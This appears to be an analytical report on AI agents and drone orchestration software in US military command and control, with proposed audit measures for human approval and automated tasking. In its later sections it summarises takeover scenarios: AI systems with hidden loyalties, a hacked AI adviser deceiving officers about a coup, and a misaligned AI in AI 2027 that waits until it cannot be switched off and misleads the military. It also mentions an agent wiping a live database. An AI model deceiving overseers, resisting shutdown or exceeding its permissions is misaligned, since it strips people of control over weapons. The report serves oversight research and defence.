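The Army's newer artillery software, the Artillery Execution Suite, runs within its new command network, NGC2. Before a large exercise in May 2026, a fire control officer in the 4th Infantry Division said it would let the team test an "autonomous sensor-to-shooter offensive digital kill chain", according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems*. But the U.S. Army's account of the exercise, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, describes a fire support officer sending the mission to the guns. "Autonomous" may have meant only that the data moved without anyone retyping it.

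Similarly, the 25th Infantry Division carried out "fully digital" fire missions in February, according to the U.S. Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army*, but a fire direction center still worked on them. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) reports that in May the same division linked sensors, artillery systems and airspace management across Hawaii, the Philippines and the continental United States. With links like these, the person who approves a strike can be an ocean away from the gun and may know only what is on the screen.

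### Agent Network

The Pentagon's best-known plan for AI agents in command and control is Agent Network, announced on June 25, 2026. The Pentagon's AI office leads it, with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names two companies: Palantir, which makes Maven, and Lumbra, whose software coordinates AI agents. The announcement describes the project as building on Palantir's earlier command and control work, but doesn't make clear whether the agents will run inside Maven.

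The agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. According to the department, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders make every decision. By that description, it is at the first of the four steps. In January, however, the Pentagon's AI strategy described the project as extending to "kill chain execution". MeriTalk reports that the agents will also support "predictive targeting" under human supervision, which could mean anything from predicting where a launcher will move next to proposing a strike on it.

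Even if the official statement is true, the agents can still have a lot of influence. If they reduce 2,000 reports to three options, the commander picks among the three and never sees what they left out. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that decides which sources to consult already holds some of the right to decide, because it determines what the commander has to reason with. Human intelligence staff have always had this power too, but a commander can ask a staff officer why a report was left out of the briefing, and the officer's explanation is usually easier to check than an agent's.

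Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports several concerns, including one from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. He has argued that language models can perform only a limited number of operations for each piece of text they produce, so they must go wrong on tasks that need more. This is a weak reason to doubt Agent Network, because an agent can work through a problem in many steps and pass difficult calculations to ordinary programs.

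Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, said the danger was a confident agent without a log or a person responsible for its decisions. He pointed to a company whose agent wiped a live database. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the program said that many offices were letting people build their own agents. The official said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

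As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a command using Agent Network in operations. The announcement called it "launched" but also referred to testing throughout development and fielding, so it may still be a prototype.

The Army may let agents act on their own sooner in cyber defense. Its Project Griffin is looking for agents to read data from sensors on Army networks and automatically carry out defensive actions, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. An Army official worried that the agents could become targets, leaving the network worse off. By October, Army Cyber Command had "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made up of agents, though this was still only a plan, according to Lawrence's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). An agent that blocks a suspicious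 account can cut a commander off from the troops if the account belongs to a headquarters, even though blocking an account seems far removed from ordering a strike.

### One operator, many drones

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. At that rate, flying 100 drones at once would take 300 to 600 people, so armed forces have strong reason to want software that lets one person direct many drones.

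The Pentagon calls this software an "orchestrator". On January 13, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which works with technology companies, opened a $100 million prize challenge for one, together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The orchestrator should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into what DIU (2026) calls "machine execution". It should work with drones from different makers on land, at sea and in the air. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led DAWG, told Defense One (2026) that troops should be able to give commands in plain language, stating the effects they want, the constraints, the timing and the priorities. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the Pentagon wants any service member to be able to do this, not just trained pilots.

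An operator might say, "Watch this road until dark, stay away from the village, and report any trucks." The software would have to turn this into a goal and a set of limits, divide the road among the available drones, send each one its route, and reassign the work when a drone ran low on power. If it gave each of 40 drones a new instruction every five minutes for two hours, it would issue 960 orders in response to one spoken order. The operator would have approved the purpose of those orders but not their specific content.

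Most of those orders would only move a drone, so any count of approvals should separate orders to move from orders to attack. The challenge is supposed to go beyond watching roads. DroneDJ (2026) reports five phases, from writing software to live demonstrations, with later ones covering "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". "Termination" could mean the end of a flight or the destruction of a target. The swarms must stay within constraints set by the operator, according to The Defense Post's *‘Voice-Controlled’ Drone Swarms?*, but a constraint in plain English can be vague. For example, "Stay away from the village" doesn't specify a distance, so the software has to choose one.

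After an internal ethics review, Google, one of the successful entrants, told the government on February 11 that it was withdrawing, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that people should stop trying to control each machine. They say that "meaningful human control", a common demand in debates about autonomous weapons, assumes unsophisticated machines and a micromanaging operator. They would have people command machines as good officers command subordinates, by setting the intent and the acceptable risk and leaving the method open. This is a reasonable description of what an orchestrator's user would do. But that style of command relies on trust and a shared understanding of the mission, and Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" on whether machines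 can meet several of its principles. For example, a lieutenant can question an order that seems to rest on a mistake, but a drone will flag the mistake only if someone has built it to detect the problem.

According to CSIS, Ukraine and Russia have already fielded orchestration. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone, and its Delta software keeps them from getting in each other's way, identifies friendly drones, and streams video with AI analysis. None of these functions involves giving orders, and people still fly most of the drones. CSIS expects such software to "eventually" make its own decisions from detection to strike.

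American law and policy may not be ready for software that issues orders. A Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". CSIS argues that software that assigns targets to drones fits this definition as well as any drone does, and that the Pentagon should review it as a weapon. The argument is persuasive, because otherwise the drones might escape review on the grounds that they only follow instructions, and the software on the grounds that it has no warhead. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

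The same CSIS paper recommends that the United States build one government-owned orchestration layer for every service's drones, whoever made them. Each manufacturer now tends to supply its own. A common layer would make the drones far more useful together, and would also give a single program a wider reach than any of the separate ones has.

### When there is no time to ask

Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, will leave less time for human review than almost any other system. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Space Force wants some of its interceptors to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, which lasts minutes at most. If an engine burns for 180 seconds, sensors need 50 seconds to detect the launch and confirm the missile's course, and the interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach it, people have 30 seconds to decide. An officer who had to authorize shots at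 ten missiles one by one would have three seconds for each.

The officer could instead approve all ten at once, or commanders could decide in advance when the software may fire. Deciding in advance gives people time to think carefully, and is probably the best available answer to a surprise attack. But the people who write the rules can't inspect the launch that later triggers them, and that launch might be a rocket carrying a satellite.

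General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has called its command software a "glue layer" that joins existing systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. Nine companies are building it. In March 2026 he said a live demonstration had shown it to be "comparable" to what the Army and the Missile Defense Agency already had, and that it was on track to be operational by 2028. The magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* reports that he gave no details, so it is unclear whether "comparable" refers to speed, reliability or the number of weapons connected.

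Officials expect AI to coordinate Golden Dome's sensors and interceptors. GovCon Wire reports that the Army is exploring AI-enabled fire control partly to reduce staffing and limit constant human oversight. The number of people who would have to approve an interception doesn't seem to be public. If it is zero, Golden Dome could become the first American system in which one program sends orders to weapons across several services without a person approving each order. That power would be limited to shooting down missiles, which makes it much less dangerous than a general power to direct forces.

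### A headquarters for drones

The Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, despite its name, as a headquarters under a four-star officer rather than an automated layer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. A November 30 memo sets an October 1, 2027, deadline for initial operational capability, when a new organization can do at least part of its job. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon intends to choose a commander by January 7.

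A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. If Congress doesn't act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. An earlier plan was for a "sub-unified" command under an existing combatant command. The fiscal 2027 budget request supports the idea with roughly $54 billion for DAWG, which previously received about $226 million, and all requests related to drones and counter-drone defenses total nearly $74 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare*.

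The new command's approved mission is mainly to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers. The part Vincent quotes doesn't mention software that would direct them.

The number of drones under one commander can differ from the number that one program can direct. Suppose the command had 10,000 drones and 2,000 operators, each directing five with separate software. One general would be in charge of all 10,000, but a faulty or hijacked program could misdirect only five. Now suppose the Army, Navy and Air Force kept their drones under their own commanders but bought the same orchestrator and ran it on connected servers. One program might then be able to send orders to every drone, even though no officer below the secretary would command them all.

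The two could still be combined. DAWG helped launch the orchestrator challenge, and CSIS considers it the best place for a common orchestration layer. A new headquarters with its own budget would find it easier than three rival services to choose one orchestrator and make everyone use it.

### Is the approval real?

Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented methods for testing military AI and found that these methods rely on eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken. One is that the system used in the field is the same as the one tested. But an agent that remembers earlier work can behave differently from one week to the next, even though nobody has updated its software.

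In one scenario, an agent reorders priorities at several levels of command. It may have understood new intelligence correctly or misread the commander's intent, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which. Each change creates new tasks for the units below, so a misreading spreads before anyone has identified it.

They ran no experiments and argue mostly from how agents and tests work. Secret programs may also have better methods than the public ones they reviewed. They think testers can still support narrower claims. For example, it may be impossible to show that an agent will always recommend sensible targets, but possible to show that it can't send an order outside a certain area.

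Richard and colleagues leave human supervision largely to future work, but they review earlier studies of it. Automation tends to improve routine performance but make people slower to recover when it fails. When people supervise machines remotely, the time they have to step in is one of the best predictors of whether they succeed, and often matters more than experience. An officer with three seconds to step in may therefore provide little protection, however well trained. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject recommendations and why.

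Four measures would describe how much control people keep over an automated chain:

- **Approval steps per order:** the number of points at which an order waits until a person acts. A chance to cancel doesn't count. The share of orders with no approval step matters more than the average. If 990 orders pass through three steps and ten pass through none, the average is 2.97, which hides the ten.
- **Orders drafted by software:** the share in which a program filled in the target, the unit and the action, even if a person then pressed "send".
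- **Orders changed or refused:** the share of those drafts that people altered or turned down, with their reasons.
- **Seconds per order:** the time between opening a draft and deciding on it. One click that releases 500 drafts after a minute gives each about a tenth of a second.

The refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how good the drafts were. In the invented example below, two headquarters each review 1,000 drafts and refuse 18:

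| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 10 | 50 |
| Bad drafts refused | 8 | 8 |
| Good drafts refused by mistake | 10 | 10 |
| Total refused | 18 | 18 |
| Bad orders sent | 2 | 42 |

Suppose the logs of two headquarters show the same refusal rate of 1.8 percent. Headquarters A has good software and reviewers who catch 80 percent of the bad drafts, while B's reviewers catch only 16 percent. The organizers of an exercise could tell the two apart by planting 50 drafts that they knew to be wrong, such as one naming a target on the no-strike list. At the same rates, A's reviewers would catch 40 and B's would catch eight.

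Review times also need to be compared with how long a proper check takes, which depends on the order. Two seconds may be enough to confirm that a missile is heading for the ship, but not to find out how old a satellite image is. An auditor could time careful reviewers on each type of order and then count how many real approvals were much faster. If a proper check takes 40 seconds and most approvals take less than five, most orders are being approved without a proper check. A long review time is weaker evidence that the reviewer did check, since they may have been doing something else.

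No armed force seems to publish any of these four figures. The software could record most of them automatically if someone turned on logging.

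## Which indicators would show that one automated layer could task large forces?

A program can task a unit without human approval only if the unit meets four conditions at once. The best indicator would therefore be the share of units that meet all four, but no armed force seems to publish it. Most of the usual measures relate to only one of the conditions.

### Four conditions in the same unit

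- **Reach:** the layer has a working connection to the unit.
- **Permission:** the layer may send the unit orders, and not only information.
- **Acceptance:** the unit acts on those orders without waiting for a person to approve each one, either at headquarters or at the receiving end.
- **Execution:** the unit can carry out the orders without a crew.

Existing systems tend to meet only some of these conditions. Maven's links to artillery units meet the first two but not the last two. A Phalanx gun comes closer to meeting the last two, but no fleet-wide program sends it orders.

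Any audit needs separate columns for acceptance and execution, which are easy to confuse. A drone that can find and strike a target by itself, but waits for an officer's code before it attacks, meets only the execution condition. A gun crew under standing orders to fire every mission that appears on its screen meets only the acceptance condition, because the crew could still change its mind.

Researchers who study AI outside the armed forces use similar categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control over it: how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and which actions it is authorized to take. The last two correspond closely to reach and permission. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends concentrating on such external features because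 a model's abilities and tendencies are much harder to determine. This seems especially sensible for a military network, because an inspector can already read a table of permissions without having to determine a model's intentions, which nobody can do reliably.

Even if many units meet all four conditions, commanders might be able to cut the connection within minutes and so stop the automated layer from tasking those units. Two further conditions would make that difficult.

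One indicator is central control of updates. If a single office or company can change the software on most of the units, it may be able to restore a permission that someone has revoked, or lock out the people trying to revoke it. The other is the lack of a working alternative, so that units can't fight or can't receive orders without the layer.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, explains how a force could lose its alternative to the automated layer without anyone planning it. Removing its AI would leave the force weaker than its rivals, so a government might feel unable to do so even after it became worried. Meanwhile, people would lose the skills they needed to take back command. An exercise could test how far this has gone. If a division handles 200 fire missions on a normal day, handling 150 on a day without the layer would show that it has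 a good alternative, while handling ten would show that it doesn't, even if the old radios still work.

### Why separate averages mislead

In a hypothetical force of 10,000 units, a unit is anything that receives its own orders, such as an artillery battery, an aircraft or a drone. An audit finds that the layer reaches 60 percent of the units and has permission to send orders to 30 percent. Ten percent accept orders without a person's approval, and 20 percent can operate without a crew.

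If the four conditions were independent, the share of units meeting all of them would be 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0036, which is 0.36 percent, or 36 units. But if every unit that accepts orders without approval also meets the other three conditions, the same four averages give a share of 10 percent, or 1,000 units, almost 28 times as many. The share could also be zero, if the layer can't reach any of the units that accept orders without approval.

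Independence is an unlikely assumption, because the conditions tend to occur together. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one more:

| Added assumption | Calculation | Units meeting all four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None: the conditions are independent | 10,000 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 36 |
| The layer has permission only over units it reaches | 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 60 |
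| Only units without crews accept orders without approval | 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 300 |
| The layer has permission over all the units that accept orders without approval | 10,000 × 0.1 | 1,000 |

The assumption in the second row is true almost by definition, since a program can't usefully have permission to order a unit it can't contact. The third row's assumption is plausible, because an uncrewed machine is the natural place to drop an approval step. The last assumption would be true if a government bought a fleet of drones together with the software to direct them. That single purchase could create all four conditions in the same units.

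*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes a similar problem with its own estimates. An analyst who treats several routes to a disaster as independent will understate the total if the routes reinforce one another, and may count the same danger twice if they share a cause. Counting units avoids both mistakes because each unit either meets all four conditions or doesn't.

The averages can also stay the same while the overlap changes. Suppose the 1,000 units that accept orders without approval are all drones. The layer exchanges data with them, but only their own control stations may give them orders, so the overlap is zero. An administrator then lets the layer command these drones and withdraws its permission to command 1,000 crewed vehicles. The four averages are still 60, 30, 10 and 20 percent, but the overlap has risen from zero to 10 percent.

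An auditor therefore needs a register with one row per unit and a yes or no for each condition. The register should also record whether the layer may order an attack or only a change of course, and what the unit can do, since 1,000 armed drones matter more than 1,000 that carry only cameras. Nuclear forces need separate treatment because even a few of them would matter a great deal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that the Pentagon's strategy for joint command and control includes integrating nuclear command and communications. That could mean little more than shared communications, but the register would still need a definite yes or no for each condition.

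It is hard to say how large an overlap would be dangerous. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a group that researches the effects of advanced AI, says that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Three battalions of 700 soldiers each would be about half a percent of an army of 450,000. By that standard, even the low estimate in the example may not be negligible. But soldiers might be less willing to stand aside for machines than for other soldiers, so past coups may be a poor guide.

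An overlap of 10 percent also doesn't mean a 10 percent chance that someone, or some program, will misuse those units. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* gives no numbers for loss of control, even rough ones, on the grounds that the links are too speculative and the numbers would be falsely precise. Knowing how much of a force one program could direct doesn't remove that difficulty.

### How the usual measures compare

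Nobody outside the armed forces has such a register, so outsiders have to work with the measures they can get:

| Measure | Condition it bears on | Typical false alarm | How early it warns | How easily people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official milestones | Reach, loosely | A "ready" capability that only displays data | Sometimes years ahead, but vaguely | Very easily, because officials choose the definition |
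| Data links | Reach | New radios for aircraft whose pilots still decide | Years ahead, through contracts | Not easily, though replacement radios can inflate the count |
| Shared software | Reach; also permission (through write access) and the lack of an alternative (through retired systems) | Thousands of new users who only look at the map | Months to years ahead | Easily for user accounts, less easily for write access |
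| Updates | Central control of updates | Frequent updates to office programs that can't affect weapons | Early for who may sign, but with almost no warning of a malicious update | Easily for speed, less easily for the number of signatures |
| Throughput | None directly | A burst of strikes on targets that people chose before the war | Late, once the force is fighting | Easily, by changing what counts as a target |
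| Approval steps | Acceptance | A ship's self-defense gun, or drones that receive only orders to move | Late, because someone can change a setting in minutes | Fairly easily, by keeping the click and dropping the check |

Throughput is the least useful of the six indicators for this purpose. A large staff can strike hundreds of targets a day without automated tasking, and a layer that could direct 10,000 drones would have zero throughput in peacetime because it would strike nothing.

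None of the six measures covers execution. The obvious addition is a count of armed uncrewed systems, which budgets show years in advance. This count can also give false alarms, because a person may be flying each drone.

Approval steps are the most direct measure, but they give the least warning. Reach and execution depend mostly on equipment, which takes years to buy, whereas permission and acceptance are often just settings. It therefore makes sense to estimate both the number of units that meet all four conditions now and the number that would meet them if someone changed the settings. Outsiders have some chance of estimating only the second number, using contracts and budgets. In the example, if the layer can reach all 2,000 units without crews, the overlap could go from zero to 20 percent in an afternoon, without new equipment.

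Officials usually want milestones and user counts to look high, but hardly anyone will want to report a high number of orders that no person approved. Errors in that count will therefore probably understate the automated layer's power. Planting bad orders in an exercise is a fairly good check on that count, if the people who plant them don't work for the people they are testing.

Foreign forces are harder still to assess. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors measured neutron emissions to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, the SS-20, which a treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. There is no equivalent measurement for acceptance. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner can change the setting after the inspectors leave. Satellites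 can help count the drones, so foreign observers may learn a good deal about execution but almost nothing about acceptance.

### What writers on AI risk expect

Most writers who worry about AI taking control, or helping someone to take it, assume that armed forces will integrate AI deeply. They usually cite competition as the reason. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects AI in military systems within a few years. He recalls that people once promised not to connect AI to the internet, and expects the promise that "a human is always in the loop" to be abandoned too.

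Aschenbrenner is probably right that such promises weaken under pressure, but the comparison makes the change look too easy. A developer can connect a chatbot to the internet in an afternoon, while replacing the crews of an air force would take many years and a lot of money. His argument is therefore stronger for permission and acceptance than for reach and execution.

*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that approval could become empty, with a human in the loop clicking "accept, accept, accept" because events move too fast to do anything else. It compares this to the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading helped send American share prices into a sudden plunge. In a "flash war", a small AI error could set off a series of reprisals before anyone could step in. The paper suggests that explicit approval of severe or escalatory attacks matters more than approval of every minor engagement.

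Requiring more approval steps for more severe orders would be a sensible way to use scarce attention, and it suggests that auditors should count the steps separately for each level of severity. However, an automated layer can do something severe through many minor orders. Moving one drone ten kilometers towards a border is trivial, but moving 5,000 could start a war. A rule based on severity would therefore have to consider the combined effect of orders.

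A government may also hand over control because it has misjudged the threat. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) stresses that people invite AI into decisions about war, sometimes because of dangers that the technology's sellers may have exaggerated. Such exaggeration is hard to test for, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with vendors' speed figures.

Forethought gives the fullest account of how someone might actually use military AI to seize power. It describes four routes:

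1. A head of state or general gets the force's AI systems designed to obey that one person, even when the orders are illegal.
2. Someone at an AI company gives the systems a secret loyalty, which they hide until the day of the coup.
3. Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else takes over many systems at once.
4. A small group uses advanced AI to design and build its own weapons in secret.

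The first three routes require fully autonomous uncrewed systems that are already widespread in the armed forces, so the four conditions would be a good guide to them. In April 2025, Forethought judged that existing systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. It also expected the problem to be much the same whether or not engineers learn to make AI do what people intend, since a perfectly obedient system could still follow the wrong person's orders.

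In the fourth route, the plotters would build a force of their own, so no measure of the existing network would detect it. Orders for factory robots and unexplained purchases of parts would be better indicators.

Forethought's report also describes a scenario that requires little more than reach. Most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a group of plotters hacks it so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is already complete. The program never gives a unit an order, but officers who believe it may stand aside. This is a serious limit on any definition based on tasking, because a layer that only gives advice could still move crewed units if all the crews trusted it and had no other way to check what was happening.

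AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a misaligned AI from an American company. In the darker of its two endings, the president is still asking in August 2027 whether it is safe to put such systems into military command networks. That December, the AI could perhaps seize power openly, but holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug". In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and senior officers overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. In 2029, as part of a deal with China, the United States replaces the model on all its chips with a single successor. Biological weapons kill most people in mid-2030, and drones are used only to hunt down the survivors.

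AI 2027 is fiction, and its dates matter less here than what it implies about armed forces. Military integration matters in the story mainly because it makes the AI harder to switch off, and the network isn't the weapon that ends human control. The difficulty of switching the AI off corresponds to the lack of a working alternative, and the switch to one successor model is an extreme case of central control of updates. The scenario also shows the risk of treating good results as proof of safety, since the government spreads the AI through the armed forces partly because it performs so well on tests.

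Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a war that could start without anyone planning it. Remote operators command the drones at first, but armed forces hand over almost all control to AI as it gets better at directing large fleets. Each country eventually has tens of millions of drones that move in synchrony. To look tough in negotiations, leaders write stricter "red lines" into the software. The drones attack automatically when a rival crosses one, and each counterattack crosses another. Reversing the process is difficult and makes a leader look weak.

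In this scenario, both countries' systems follow their governments' instructions, and no single program controls both sides. Protecting each network from hackers and disloyal insiders would therefore not prevent the war. An auditor would have to check how many units may attack under a rule written in advance, and how quickly a person could suspend that rule.

### Do real networks work that way?

These writers mostly discuss what AI might be able to do and say less about radios, security levels or the habits of military services. People who have worked with real networks could reasonably object that military systems are far less connected than the scenarios suggest.

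GAO's audit of CJADC2 showed that the services are rivals, which is good evidence that no program will soon direct the whole American military. It is weaker evidence that no program will direct one service's drones, and Forethought's point about battalions suggests that controlling part of the military could be enough. Rivalry would still help if such a program went wrong, because a service outside its control could fight back.

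Separate classified networks also limit which units a program can task, because it normally can't send an order to a unit on another network unless someone has built a gateway. Armed forces are building these gateways, and in the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis trial, target data crossed three networks. Separation also gives little protection against faults in the software itself. If two networks run the same program, one bad update could affect both, even if they aren't connected.

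Jamming can stop a layer from sending new orders to drones, but the protection is limited. It also gives armed forces a strong reason to build drones that can continue without a connection, which makes acceptance and execution more common. A drone that loses contact after receiving its orders may carry them out anyway, and then nobody can call it back. A coup would also happen at home, where no foreign enemy is jamming the signal. Loyal troops might jam it themselves if they had the equipment nearby and knew which frequencies to block.

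Crews and staff officers can refuse a task. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives an example from September 1983, when Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to report such detections to his superiors, decided that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds.

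Refusal can be a strong safeguard even when each crew is unlikely to refuse. Suppose an unlawful order goes to 50 crews and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 99.5 percent, and one refusal might be enough to raise the alarm. If all 50 see the same convincing briefing and react in the same way, the chance falls to 10 percent. The safeguard therefore depends on crews having separate sources of information as well as the right to refuse, and it is absent in units without crews.

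Forethought recommends buying from several vendors, so that if one company's drones had a secret loyalty, the others could resist them. It adds that the vendors should use AI from different developers, since otherwise one developer could compromise them all. Even that may not be enough if the developers copy one another's methods, because a weakness in a method could spread with it. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario with three leading American AI companies, one company finds a new way for its models to reason and a competitor quickly adopts it.

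A larger problem with relying on vendor diversity is that the Pentagon wants an orchestrator that can direct drones from many makers. Buying from twenty manufacturers would then protect against a hidden fault in one maker's drones, but not against misuse of the orchestrator, which could send orders to drones from all twenty. Vendor diversity would limit the power of one program only if there were more than one orchestrator, with different people in charge of each.

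All five obstacles would be weakest in a new fleet of drones bought to work with one orchestrator. Such a fleet could belong to one command, run on one network, act alone when jammed and have no crews who could refuse orders. An average over the whole military would hide this weakness, because most other units would still have crews, old radios and several layers of officers.

### The case for a common layer

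Separate systems aren't necessarily safer than a common layer. Orders sent by telephone and spreadsheet leave poor records, and it is hard to tell who had access to what. If someone steals the account of an officer who uses five systems, five administrators have to be found to close it. With a common layer, one administrator could close it everywhere at once.

Central records would also make the unit-by-unit register far easier to produce. A program could compile it every night from the permission settings and logs, whereas auditing separate systems would take months and the results would be out of date by the end. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* acknowledges that AI-enabled monitoring could make emerging problems easier to observe. Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup, which would be easier to arrange in one layer than in fifty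 programs of different ages.

A common layer also lets administrators set narrow limits once and apply them everywhere. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) recommends giving an AI system only the access and permissions its mission requires. In one of the paper's examples, removing two permissions stops a system from overclassifying documents or leaking them to people without clearance, but still lets it take the correct action. By the same logic, a program that plans routes for drones needs permission to move them, but not to release their weapons.

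These advantages probably outweigh the risks while the layer mostly shares information. But the power to revoke access can also be used to seize control, because an administrator who can lock out a traitor in one minute can lock out loyal officers just as quickly. Forethought recommends remote off-switches for autonomous weapons, hard-coded so that they don't depend on an AI model behaving correctly. But it also expects a hacker to disable some systems and use the rest, and control of the off-switches would make that easier.

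Splitting control over access and shutdown among several officials makes it harder to abuse. Suppose that five officials in different organizations each hold a key, and three must agree before anyone can revoke access across the force, restore it or switch off the weapons. A plotter would have to recruit or deceive three of them, while the loss of any two keys wouldn't block an emergency shutdown. Copies of the logs should go to an inspector outside the chain of command, because an administrator who controls the only copy can delete the evidence. Forethought similarly proposes that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons require approval from several people, and from more people for bigger changes of objective.

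Armed forces could test all of this in an exercise where the key holders revoke the layer's permission to command a few hundred drones without warning. Observers would record how long the last drone took to stop accepting the layer's orders, whether an update could restore the permission without the key holders' consent, and how much of the mission the operators could still carry out by other means.
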